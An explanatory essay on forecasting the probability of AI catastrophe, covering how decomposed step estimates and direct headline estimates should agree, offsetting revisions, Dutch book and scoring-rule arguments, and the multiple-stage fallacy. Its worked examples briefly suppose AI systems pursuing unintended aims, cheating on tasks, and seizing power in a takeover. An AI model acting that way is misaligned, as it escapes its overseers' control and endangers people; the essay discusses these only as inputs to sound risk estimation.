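# Do the parts match the total? Decomposed and direct estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe

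## Two ways to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe

Researchers, company executives and professional forecasters estimate the probability that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe for humanity as a whole, informally called p(doom). A person can estimate it directly by considering the whole question at once, or can divide the catastrophe into parts, estimate the probability of each part and calculate the total. The two methods should agree, and a change in the parts would normally change the total, but sometimes it doesn't.

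Suppose a forecaster thinks a catastrophe requires three steps. First, companies must build AI systems capable of overpowering human institutions. Second, at least one of those systems must pursue aims its makers did not intend. Third, human countermeasures must fail. The forecaster puts the probability of each step, given the earlier ones, at 50%, 40% and 25%, and multiplies them to get 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.05, or 5%. A year later, AI has advanced faster than expected and tests have found more misbehaviour, so the forecaster raises the first two probabilities to 80% and 50%. The forecaster also has more confidence in the countermeasures, and halves the third probability to 12.5%. The product, 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.125, is again 5%.

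The first two changes together double the product and the third halves it, so the total stays at 5%. Changes whose effects cancel are called *offsetting revisions*. The forecaster may have learned three separate things that happened to cancel, or may have had 5% in mind all along and adjusted the last step to get back to it. The second case would suggest *anchoring*, which means staying closer to an earlier or suggested number than the evidence warrants. The six probabilities are the same in both cases, so they can't show which one happened. An unchanged total is justified only if the reasons for each change hold up without reference to that total.

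The *headline estimate* is the single probability of the catastrophe as a whole, and its *components* are the probabilities it can be broken down into. A headline estimate is a *recomposed estimate* if someone calculates it from components, and a *direct*, or holistic, estimate if someone judges it as a whole. A figure of "5%" reported without its method could be either.

### Degrees of belief and the rules for combining them

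Nobody can calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe from how often one has happened, so the estimates are degrees of belief. A forecaster who gives 5% thinks the event is about as likely as drawing the one marked ticket out of twenty. Some people who give such estimates put little trust in them. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern neural networks, puts the risk at 10% to 20%, but he told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess" (Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*). Even if the estimates are guesses, they have to be consistent with one another, and the rules of probability determine whether they are.

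Decomposed estimates rely mostly on *conditional probabilities*. A conditional probability, written P(B | A), is the probability of B if A is true. For example, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if AI systems acting against their developers' intentions seize effectively all power, there is about a 25% chance that every human dies. This figure doesn't measure how likely a takeover is, so someone who thinks takeover is nearly impossible could accept it without becoming more worried.

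**Multiplying steps.** When a catastrophe requires several things to happen together, the *chain rule* gives its probability:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

If a forecaster puts the probability of takeover at 20% and accepts Greenblatt's 25% for extinction given takeover, the probability of extinction through takeover is 0.20 × 0.25 = 5%. The second factor must be conditional on takeover. Multiplying 20% by the overall 5% chance of extinction through takeover would give 1%, because it would count the probability of takeover twice.

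**Averaging over scenarios.** Sometimes the natural division is into different worlds in which the catastrophe might happen, rather than steps on the way to it. The *law of total probability* covers this case. The forecaster lists scenarios that exclude one another and together cover everything, estimates the risk inside each, and averages the results, weighting each scenario by its own probability:

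P(C) = P(S₁) × P(C | S₁) + P(S₂) × P(C | S₂) + …

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May and June 2026 survey that asked a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts) and members of the public about the risk under slow and rapid AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant; in the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert put the chance that AI kills more than 10% of humanity by 2050 at 1% under slow progress and 5% under rapid progress. If those were the only two possibilities and a forecaster using these estimates gave rapid progress a 25% chance, the total would be 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 5% = 2%. If the forecaster instead considered the two scenarios equally likely, the total would rise to 3% with no change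 in either conditional estimate.

The median expert did answer 2% when no scenario was specified. I wouldn't give the match much weight, because many scenarios are possible between AI as an assistant and AI that is superior to humans all round.

**Adding hazards.** A catastrophe may also have several independent-looking causes, any one of which would be enough. Here the forecaster adds, and then takes off the overlap so as not to count the same outcomes twice:

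P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Correcting for overlap can change the total substantially. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over several anonymous rounds. If governments and companies carried on as usual, the panel's mean probability of catastrophic harm between late 2025 and late 2030 was 21.5% from dangerous AI capabilities and 21.0% from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks. These add up to 42.5%, but the sum may count some catastrophes twice because, as the researchers point out, an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both. If the two hazards were statistically independent, the chance of at least one would be about 38%. If every weapons catastrophe were also a dangerous-capabilities catastrophe, it would be 21.5%.

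The problem gets worse across the whole list, where the experts put 18 of the 24 risks at 10% or more. Adding these gives at least 180%, which is impossible for a probability. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a probability of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues endorse neither figure, because they did not ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe and they expect the outcomes to be correlated. Each expert also rated only risks within their own expertise, so any one expert may not have held all 18 estimates.

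Greenblatt's 25% is a tidier example of adding. He gives 15% to extinction as a by-product of AI-run industrial expansion, 4% to AI systems whose goal is to kill people, and 5% to deaths in the takeover itself if the expansion has not already killed everyone. That condition removes the overlap between the first and third routes. The three add up to a little under 25%.

The choice between multiplying and adding probabilities limits what the total can be, whatever the individual estimates are. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's argument, in which catastrophe requires all six premises to hold, with Nate Soares's, in which any of several conditions would be enough. The total can't exceed the smallest component in the first kind of model or fall below the largest in the second. Both are simplifications,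 and a fuller model would mix them. If the forecaster with the three steps also saw an independent 2% risk of an AI-assisted pandemic on the same scale, the total would be 6.9%, and the original 5% would cover only one route.

### Coherence

A set of probabilities is *coherent* when it obeys these rules, so that the headline matches the figure its components imply. Suppose a forecaster gives the three steps 50%, 40% and 25% but says, on reflection, that the overall risk is 10%. These estimates are incoherent, because the steps multiply to 5%. At least one number has to change, but the rules don't determine which. The forecaster could lower the headline to 5%, raise the last step to 50%, or adjust several numbers slightly.

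Coherence alone doesn't make estimates accurate. The forecaster's old and new sets of estimates are each coherent, but both could be far from the truth.

A panel's median estimates can be inconsistent with each other even when each member's own estimates are consistent. Suppose three people use a two-step model. The first gives the steps probabilities of 10% and 90%, the second 90% and 10%, and the third 50% and 50%. Multiplying each person's two numbers gives overall estimates of 9%, 9% and 25%, with a median of 9%. But the median for each step is 50%, and multiplying those medians gives 25%. A mismatch between a panel's published estimates for the steps and its published overall estimate is therefore not by itself evidence that anyone on the panel reasoned badly.

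### Which catastrophe, and by when

Estimates can be compared only if they concern the same event, and "AI catastrophe" has at least three common meanings. Most of the large surveys use it to mean a *global catastrophe*, in which more than 10% of the people alive at the start of some five-year period die by the end of it. Others use it to mean extinction. A third meaning is permanent disempowerment, in which people may survive but permanently lose control of their future. *Existential catastrophe* covers extinction and any equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, so it also includes the worst cases of disempowerment.

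Even careful writers use terms for AI catastrophe loosely. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, for instance, uses "x-risk", short for existential risk, to mean only extinction by AI, though he states this choice in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026). *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a small survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked what counts as doom, and about 80% of the 21 respondents did not include disempowerment. The sample is too small to show much about the field, but the answers show that two people can compare p(doom) figures when only one of them counts disempowerment.

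Extinction would always include a global catastrophe, the death of 10% of people, because however slowly humanity died out, there would be a last five years in which everybody still living died. Extinction therefore cannot be more likely than a global catastrophe by the same date. The dates often differ, though. Greenblatt counts any extinction that a takeover causes within 300 years, while the Forecasting Research Institute's questions stop at 2100. Disempowerment cannot be ranked with these two events by severity, since an AI system could take control and leave nearly everyone alive, or a war fought with AI weapons could kill a billion people and leave the survivors in charge.

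Estimates vary widely with the threshold for harm, even within a single survey. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert gave 2% to an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2050, but 62% to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the same date. Saeri and colleagues set their threshold for "catastrophic" between the two, at more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable but less tangible damage. The large gap between their 21.5% and the institute's 2% may therefore reflect little disagreement.

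The estimate depends just as much on the deadline. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard on which several leading AI models estimate the probability of the same global catastrophe over different periods. On one day in September 2026, their median estimate for a catastrophe caused by AI was 0.01% within twelve months, 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The estimate for 2100 is more than a thousand times the one for twelve months.

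Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes the psychologist Philip Tetlock's remedy for vague forecasts, which was to tie each one to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. Harford notes that waiting is not fully satisfactory when the forecast is that everyone will die, but forecasters can still specify a measure and a deadline.

### Headline numbers in circulation

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that AI "could kill all humans" and that he personally put the chance at more than 10% "within the next decade". For a forecast of this kind, the statement is precise, with an event, a period and a lower bound. Soon afterwards, Shendruk (2026) quoted the post accurately in *Stop trusting the extinction math* but a few lines later gave the deadline as 2030. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance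 over ten years would mean a little over 4% by the end of 2030, so the error more than doubles the implied annual risk.

The event being estimated can also change when someone else reports it. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, cites the safety researcher Paul Christiano in support of Hubinger, but the quotation from Christiano is about a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", which people might survive.

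Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the most widely repeated figure. Asked for his p(doom) at a public event in September 2025, he said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" and a 75% chance of their going really, really well, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). The two add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a middling future and suggests that he was speaking loosely. He also didn't specify an event or a date. A year later, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) listed the 25% alongside Hinton's 10% to 20% for human extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute restated it as a 25% chance of extinction "within the next few decades" and compared it with the experts' 2% for a global catastrophe by 2050. Some of that gap is surely a real difference of opinion, but nobody can work out how much from the two numbers.

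Amodei gave no components either. Axios noted in 2025 that he had named 25% before, so his overall estimate stayed the same while the technology changed a good deal. Outsiders can't tell whether his view of every step also stayed the same, or whether some steps came to look more dangerous and others less, and the changes cancelled out.

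## When a total can stay fixed while its parts change

A headline can stay at 25%, as Amodei's did, while the view behind it changes a good deal, provided that the changes cancel. For a chain of steps it is easy to work out how much cancelling that takes, because logarithms turn the chain rule's product into a sum:

log P(catastrophe) = log p₁ + log p₂ + log p₃

Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities of the three steps, each given the earlier steps. When the forecaster revises them, the log of the total changes by the sum of the changes in the three logs, so the total stays the same only if those changes sum to zero.

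The revisions in the opening example meet this condition. Base-2 logs make the sums easy to read because a doubling counts as +1 and a halving as −1.

| Step | Old | New | Multiplied by | Change in log₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies build capable enough AI | 50% | 80% | 1.6 | +0.68 |
| A system pursues unintended aims | 40% | 50% | 1.25 | +0.32 |
| Countermeasures fail | 25% | 12.5% | 0.5 | −1.00 |
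| Total | 5% | 5% | 1 | 0 |

If the forecaster had raised only the first two steps, the total would have doubled from 5% to 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 10%. Anyone who accepts both increases, leaves the third step at 25% and still answers 5% has made an arithmetic mistake, regardless of the evidence.

The total stays fixed when the proportional changes in its steps cancel out. In percentage points, the first two steps rise by a combined 40 and the third falls by only 12.5, so someone skimming the list could easily think the forecaster had become much more worried. Steps that are already likely have little room to rise, and one at 80% can increase the total by at most a quarter. Once the first two steps have happened, the total equals the third probability. Keeping it at 5% would then mean giving the countermeasures a 95% chance of working, up from the forecaster's original 75%.

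### Revisions that cancel for good reasons

The most obvious good reason for a total to stay fixed is evidence that points both ways. A forecaster can check for this by estimating the total with each piece of news alone. In the example, the total would be 10% with only the news about faster progress and more misbehaviour, and 2.5% with only the news about countermeasures. If the forecaster really would have announced 10% before hearing about the countermeasures, the revisions are sound and happen to cancel out, leaving the total at 5%.

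Direct estimates can return to their starting point in the same way. A probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19. Evidence that is twice as likely when a catastrophe is coming as when one isn't doubles the odds to 2 to 19, a probability of about 9.5%. Later evidence that is half as likely when a catastrophe is coming as when one isn't brings the odds back to 1 to 19.

These calculations assume that the second piece of evidence should change the estimate by the same amount once the forecaster knows the first, which is often doubtful with AI. The third step is the probability that countermeasures fail against systems like those in the first two steps. If those systems look more capable than before, successful tests on weaker systems are less reliable evidence that the countermeasures will work, and the tests alone don't justify cutting the third probability by as much as half.

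The probability of a later step can also fall *because* that of an earlier one has risen. Suppose the second step covers any unintended aim, and the forecaster's original 40% counted only severe cases. Tests then show that mild cases, such as systems that cheat on their tasks, are common too. The forecaster raises the step to 80%, with 40% for severe cases and 40% for cases that are only mild. If countermeasures fail in a quarter of the severe cases and in none of the mild ones, they fail in an eighth of all cases. The total is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.125, which is still 5%.

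This is a *composition effect*. The conditional probability has halved because it now covers a different mix of cases, though the forecaster is no more optimistic about the severe ones. The mix determines the size of the fall, so the forecaster can't choose it freely. If mild cases carried even a 2% risk, the third step would be 13.5% and the total 5.4%.

Redefining a step can have the same effect without any new evidence. The forecaster might narrow the second step to aims that lead an AI system to seek power, and lower its probability from 40% to 16%. The third step would then have to rise from 25% to 62.5% to express the same beliefs. This holds only if the excluded cases cannot lead to catastrophe.

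Reclassifying cancer patients can change the survival rates of individual stages without changing the overall rate. Doctors sort oesophageal cancers into four stages, and the rules for doing so changed in 2010. In *Relative prognostic value of TNM7 vs TNM6 in staging oesophageal cancer*, Reid, Sanyaolu and colleagues (2011) applied the new rules to 202 patients already staged under the old ones. Stage I grew from 23 patients to 43, and its five-year survival fell from 78.3% to 62.2%. Stage II shrank from 80 patients to 56, and its survival rose from 46.3% to 50.7%. Weighting each stage's survival by its number of patients gives an overall rate of about 35.7% under either set of rules, because the patients and their outcomes were the same.

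Reid and colleagues call this the Will Rogers phenomenon, after the comedian's joke that migrants from Oklahoma to California raised the average intelligence of both states. Survival can even improve in every group at once, as *What Does Standard 5.8 Measure?*, a 2026 article on lung cancer surgery, explains. When doctors examine more lymph nodes, they find hidden cancer in some patients and move them from the group without affected nodes to the group with them. The first group loses its worst cases and the second gains patients who are better off than its average, so both survival rates rise even though no patient lives longer.

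The surgeons could confirm that the new definition explained the change by counting the same patients under both definitions. Forecasters have no patients to count, so anyone who attributes a drop in a component's probability to a new definition should be able to say which cases moved out of that component.

Where hazards add up, a small one can change a lot and hardly affect the total. If a forecaster adds an independent 0.1% risk of an AI-assisted pandemic to the 5% from the chain, and then triples that risk to 0.3%, the total goes from about 5.1% to 5.3%, and both round to 5%. In a chain, halving any step halves the product, but rounding can still hide smaller changes. Raising the third step from 23% to 27% takes the total from 4.6% to 5.4%, and both of these also round to 5%. Answering only in multiples of five or ten can hide much bigger changes.

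### Changing the weights of scenarios

Sometimes a forecaster changes their mind only about how likely each scenario is. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 2% in a safer scenario and 10% in a more dangerous one, and the forecaster gives the dangerous scenario a 25% chance. The total is 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 10% = 4%. After a year of fast progress, the forecaster decides that the two scenarios are equally likely. If the risk within each scenario hasn't changed, the total must rise to 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10% = 6%.

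The rule behind this is *Jeffrey conditioning*, after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. Ordinary conditioning covers the case in which someone becomes certain of a fact. Jeffrey's rule covers experience that only shifts the weights in the law of total probability:

P_new(C) = P_old(C | S₁) × P_new(S₁) + P_old(C | S₂) × P_new(S₂) + …

This calculation combines new scenario weights with old conditional risks. With two scenarios of unequal risk, any change in the weights changes the total. With three or more, the effects can cancel out. For example, the total stays the same if probability moves from a medium-risk scenario to a lower-risk one and a higher-risk one in the right proportions.

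Jeffrey's rule depends on the conditional risks staying the same, a condition philosophers call *rigidity*. *Radical Probabilism and Bayesian Conditioning* (2022) notes that Jeffrey himself denied that the condition always holds. In *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II*, Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2010) start from the single aim of making beliefs as accurate as possible. They find that Jeffrey's rule conflicts with that aim unless one assumes rigidity, and they derive a different rule for cases without it.

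So a forecaster who moves to even odds and keeps the total at 4% hasn't necessarily broken a law of probability. They may have lowered the risk in the dangerous scenario from 10% to 6%, perhaps because the same fast progress produced better tools for controlling AI. But lowering that risk is a separate judgment, and the evidence that progress is fast doesn't by itself support it.

### When the model may be wrong

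A forecaster may also keep the headline nearly still because they don't trust the model that produced the components. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how this should go. A risk assessment, they point out, gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

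P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A hypothetical report puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it is, the total risk is just over one in a million. Nearly all of that comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed, so halving or doubling the report's own figure would barely change the total.

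Flaws on this scale are common. Ord and colleagues discuss a safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York, which estimated the chance of creating a dangerous form of matter at less than two in a billion for each year of operation. The analysis took about 30 steps, so even a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere, more than a million times the risk it reported. After the collider had been running for five years, the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom did find a gap in the argument, although their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower.

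Models of AI catastrophe have much less support than particle physics, and a forecaster could reasonably give one a low weight. Ord and colleagues divide an argument's soundness into an adequate theory, an adequate model given that theory, and correct calculations. If a forecaster assigns these probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%, the argument's weight is 0.1. Suppose the model's estimate is 10% and the forecaster thinks the risk is 2% if the argument is unsound. The total is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.8%. If new components double the model's estimate to 20%, the total rises only to 3.8%.

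This is probably the best defence of a headline that barely changes when its components do. But a forecaster who relies on it concedes that the components have little to do with the headline, since most of it comes from the 2%, which needs its own justification. The forecaster also must not lower the weight just because the model's answer is unwelcome. To keep the total at 2.8% after the model's answer doubled, the forecaster would have to cut the weight from 10% to about 4.4%. That would be fair if the components had doubled because of something that made the model look unreliable. Otherwise it resembles what Ord and colleagues call expectation bias, "the tendency to reach the desired answer rather than the correct one".

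One objection to their argument is that doubt about a calculation could lower the estimated risk as easily as raise it. They accept this in general, but doubt raises the estimate in their examples because almost any fallback estimate is higher than one in a billion. In the AI example, it lowers the estimate from 10% to 2.8%. A second objection is that the doubt never goes away, since every argument might be flawed. They answer that a second, independent argument reduces it. For AI risk, that would mean a model with different steps and assumptions, because having more people fill in the same model would leave its flaws in place.

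### What to expect of the next estimate

Probability theory also limits how a forecaster can expect their own headline to change. Eliezer Yudkowsky named the limit in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. For any hypothesis H and any evidence E that may or may not turn up,

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

The left side is today's estimate, which must equal the right side, the average of the two estimates the forecaster might hold after looking, weighted by how likely each is. So a high chance of a small increase has to come with a low chance of a large decrease.

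The rule fixes only the average of the possible future estimates, so it is not a reason for the headline estimate to stay the same. The forecaster at 4% puts the risk at 2% in one scenario and 10% in the other. If next year will reveal which scenario is real, there is a 75% chance that the estimate falls to 2% and a 25% chance that it rises to 10%. The average is 4%, but next year's estimate is certain not to be 4%. A forecaster who expects informative news therefore can't consistently expect to give the same answer afterwards.

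The direction of a change can be predictable too. *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023) explains this with an example from the researcher Katja Grace. You are in a boat, and you think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles downstream. If there is one, there is a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill you, so your risk of dying is 8%. If there isn't, a sign one mile down will say so. Most likely you will pass the one-mile mark without seeing a sign, and your estimate will rise to 10%. If you do see the sign, it will fall to zero. The average of these two estimates, weighted by their probabilities, is still 8%. Similarly, someone who thinks that advanced AI is likely to arrive, and likely to be safe, should expect to become slightly more worried as it gets closer.

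Carlsmith made this check on his own numbers. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that people would develop the relevant kind of advanced AI by then at 65%. Together these imply a risk of about 8% if the technology arrives. He realised that he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant when facing such a machine, and he soon more than doubled his overall estimate.

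By the same rules, Carlsmith should have thought in 2021 that his estimate was less than 50% likely ever to double, because the chance of a probability later growing by a factor of *x* is at most 1/*x*. He considers whether new evidence since then was strong enough to justify the change, and allows that he may simply have been wrong the first time. He advises people in that position to admit the mistake and adopt the better number, even if that makes their earlier self look inconsistent. An old headline estimate carries no weight beyond the evidence behind it.

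Time alone can also shift an estimate that has a deadline. A reader's comment on Carlsmith's essay describes someone who thinks there is a 1% risk of doom each year until 2050 and none afterwards. That person's estimate falls with every year that passes safely. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe in the next 25 years at 5% and spreads the risk evenly. After five years without one, the figure should be about 4%. A forecaster who still says 5% for the same deadline has raised their estimate of the annual risk by a quarter, perhaps without noticing.

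### Why the headline and the components should agree

All of this assumes that a person's probabilities should obey the rules of probability, and there are two standard arguments that they should.

The older one is about betting. If you think an event is 51% likely to happen and 51% likely *not* to happen, you should be willing to pay 51 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it happens and 51 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains, if you buy both, you pay $1.02 for a pair that is certain to pay exactly $1. Philosophers call a set of bets with a guaranteed loss a *Dutch book*.

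The same trick works on a forecaster whose headline disagrees with its components. The earlier forecaster gave the three steps 50%, 40% and 25% but put the overall risk at 10%. A bookmaker sells this forecaster a ticket for $10 that pays $100 if the catastrophe happens, which is a fair price at 10%. The bookmaker then bets the forecaster $5 that the first step will happen, at the forecaster's own odds, with any winnings rolled over to the next step. The $5 becomes $10 if the first step happens, $25 if the second does too, and $100 if all three do. In that case, the forecaster collects $100 on the ticket and pays out $100 on the rolling bet. If any step fails, neither bet pays out. Either way, the forecaster loses $5, because the ticket cost $10 and the bookmaker's stake brought in only $5.

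(Nobody could collect on human extinction, so the bets are a thought experiment.)

Anyone whose betting odds break the rules of probability is provably open to a set of bets like this. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved in 1955 that nobody whose odds obey the rules is open to one, at least for a finite set of ordinary bets. The argument needs both theorems, since obeying the rules would be pointless if it left people just as exposed.

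The Dutch book argument faces several objections. The forecaster can refuse to bet. A careless bookmaker might take the wrong side of every bet and give the forecaster a guaranteed profit, which the philosopher Alan Hájek calls a "Czech book". The argument also assumes that the fair price for several bets together is the sum of their separate prices, which *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) states as the Package Principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample: a man with $4 who needs $2 for the bus might take either of two $2 bets, but not both, because losing both would leave him without the fare.

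These objections work well against the claim that incoherent people will lose money. Many philosophers therefore follow Frank Ramsey's original remarks from the 1920s and read the argument as exposing an inconsistency. The forecaster values the same ticket at $10 or $5 depending on how someone describes it. This reading fits a headline estimate and its components unusually well, because both answer the same question. But it doesn't show that every incoherent person is unreasonable, since someone with dozens of estimates may have better uses for their time than removing every small conflict among them.

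The second argument is about accuracy rather than betting. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose we score both of the forecaster's answers about the catastrophe, the 5% that the steps imply and the 10% headline, and compare them with answering 7.5% both times.

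| | 5% and 10% | 7.5% and 7.5% |
|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 0.0125 | 0.01125 |
| Catastrophe | 1.7125 | 1.71125 |

The matching pair scores better whatever happens. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) proves a general form of this result. For every incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set scores better in every possible outcome. If a set is coherent, no other set scores at least as well in every outcome.

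Their proof covers all *proper* scoring rules, which give people their best expected score when they report what they believe. The main objection is that the conclusion depends on the choice of rule. If we score the plain gap instead of its square, the two pairs in the table tie, at 0.15 without a catastrophe and 1.85 with one, and this argument for coherence fails. Predd and colleagues object that scoring the plain gap rewards exaggeration, since someone who believes 60% can expect a better score by announcing 65%. They assume that the overall score is the sum of the scores for the separate events, but *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) obtains the result under much weaker conditions.

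Betting arguments depend on the practical results of the choices that beliefs lead to, while the accuracy argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) explains, depends only on how good the beliefs are as beliefs. The accuracy argument doesn't single out 7.5% or settle which of the forecaster's numbers should change. Answering 5% both times scores better than answering 10% both times if there is no catastrophe, and worse if there is one, so neither pair of answers is more accurate in every possible outcome.

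### Components chosen to fit

The same theorems apply to a forecaster who is determined to stay at 5% and works backwards. The forecaster can estimate the first two steps from the evidence and then set the third to 5% divided by their product. If the first two are 80% and 50%, the third is 12.5%. If they rise to 90% and 70%, the third falls to 7.9%, and at 95% and 90% it falls to 5.8%. Each set is coherent, so no bookmaker can build a Dutch book against it and no rival forecast is sure to score better. The method fails only if the first two steps multiply to less than 5%.

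A forecaster who commits in advance to keeping the total fixed is being inconsistent. The original 50%, 40% and 25% imply a 10% risk of catastrophe if the first step happens. Suppose the forecaster announces that they will still answer 5% if they learn only that the first step has happened. A bookmaker can sell them a $100 catastrophe ticket for $10, refundable if the first step doesn't happen, and buy it back for $5 if it does. Adding one side bet on the first step guarantees the forecaster a loss of $2.50 whether or not that step happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drawing on the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, explains that the bookmaker needs to know the plan beforehand. A forecaster who has no plan, and each year picks whatever probability for the third step brings the total back to 5%, gives the bookmaker nothing to exploit.

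## Does multiplying many steps make the answer too low?

When the steps multiply to less than the headline estimate, a forecaster can decide that the steps are wrong instead of lowering the headline estimate. People who write about AI risk call one possible problem with the steps the *multiple-stage fallacy*. Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, describes it as listing the stages an event has to pass through, giving each a probability, and multiplying them to get a small number. He argues that this can make almost any event look unlikely.

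Yudkowsky's main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. Trump had passed the first four stages by the time Yudkowsky wrote. Silver's estimates implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave Trump 74%, and he went on to win the nomination.

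One win doesn't refute a 2% forecast, since events with a 2% probability happen one time in fifty. The gap between 25% and 74% is stronger evidence against it because both figures cover the same two stages. But traders in 2016 also knew things Silver couldn't have known in 2015.

It also isn't clear that multiplication produced the 2%. *Not Even Nate Silver Got Donald Trump Right*, by Grindley, reports that Silver dismissed Trump from the start without relying on the numbers, and raised his estimate very slowly. Silver himself admitted, "We didn't just get unlucky: We made a big mistake." The Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose* criticizes his website, FiveThirtyEight, for having "committed to a wrong path" with the six-stage theory. If Silver already thought Trump had almost no chance, the six coin flips may only have expressed that view as a calculation. The error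 would then be as much an example of anchoring as of bad multiplication.

### Three errors in the steps

The first error Yudkowsky lists is forgetting that the earlier steps have happened. The probability of each later step has to be conditional on all the earlier steps having happened. He suspects that when Silver estimated Trump's chance of collecting delegates, he pictured Trump as he was in August 2015, rather than as a candidate who had already been winning until March.

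The error can be large when the steps share a cause. Suppose a catastrophe requires a company to release a dangerous AI system, inspectors to miss the warning signs, and governments to fail to shut the system down. A forecaster thinks society is equally likely to be complacent or vigilant about AI. Each step has a 90% chance of happening if society is complacent and a 10% chance if it is vigilant, so each has a 50% chance overall.

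| Step | Ignoring the earlier steps | Given the earlier steps |
|---|---|---|
| A company releases a dangerous system | 50% | 50% |
| Inspectors miss the warning signs | 50% | 82% |
| Governments fail to shut it down | 50% | 89% |
| Product | 12.5% | 36.5% |

The right-hand column is correct. Each failure is evidence of complacency, so after the first one the forecaster should be 90% sure that society is complacent, and after the second almost 99% sure. Averaging over the two kinds of society gives the same answer: 0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 36.5%.

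A shared theory can also link the steps. If early steps that a forecaster thought unlikely do happen, they count in favour of whoever predicted them, and the forecaster should give that person's view of the later steps more weight. Yudkowsky suspects that even people who know this rule adjust their estimates too little when they only imagine being surprised, compared with how much they adjust when the surprise is real.

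Ignoring the earlier steps can make the product too high as well as too low. If a dangerous release would frighten governments into acting, they are less likely to fail after one than they are overall, and a forecaster who overlooks this will multiply by too high a probability.

People tend to avoid high probabilities and give ones closer to the middle of the scale. If the estimate for each step is slightly too low as a result, the errors compound when the steps are multiplied. The table shows the total when every step has the same probability.

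| Probability of each step | 3 steps | 6 steps | 12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 74% | 54% |
| 90% | 73% | 53% | 28% |
| 85% | 61% | 38% | 14% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 1.6% | 0.02% |

If the right probability for each of six steps is 95%, a forecaster who says 85% for each gets a total of 38% instead of 74%. Each answer is only 10 percentage points too low, but the total is about half what it should be. To reach 90% over twelve steps, the forecaster would have to average about 99.1% per step. Yudkowsky thinks people who have read a lot about overconfidence are especially likely to make this mistake, because such high numbers seem reckless to them, and their caution about each step leads to an extreme overall estimate.

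Pulling probabilities towards the middle out of caution lowers the total only if the steps really are likely. Suppose the right probability is 95% for each of five steps and 5% for a sixth, which gives a total of 3.9%. A forecaster who moves these to 85% and 15% gets 6.7%. Someone who thinks one step in an AI catastrophe is close to impossible could therefore argue that overly cautious probabilities make the risk look too *high*.

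**Leaving out other routes.** Multiplying the steps in a chain gives the probability of only one route to the outcome. In the opening example, the second step was that an AI system pursues unintended aims. Suppose that when capable AI exists and no system pursues unintended aims, there is still a 5% chance that people deliberately use AI to cause the catastrophe. That adds 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.05 = 1.5%, raising the total from 5% to 6.5%.

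For this reason, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, object to multiplying one universal list of factors such as capability, autonomy and access. They point out that human misuse may begin with a system that works as intended, and that some routes to catastrophe start at a later stage. They analyse the routes separately and don't estimate a probability for any of them.

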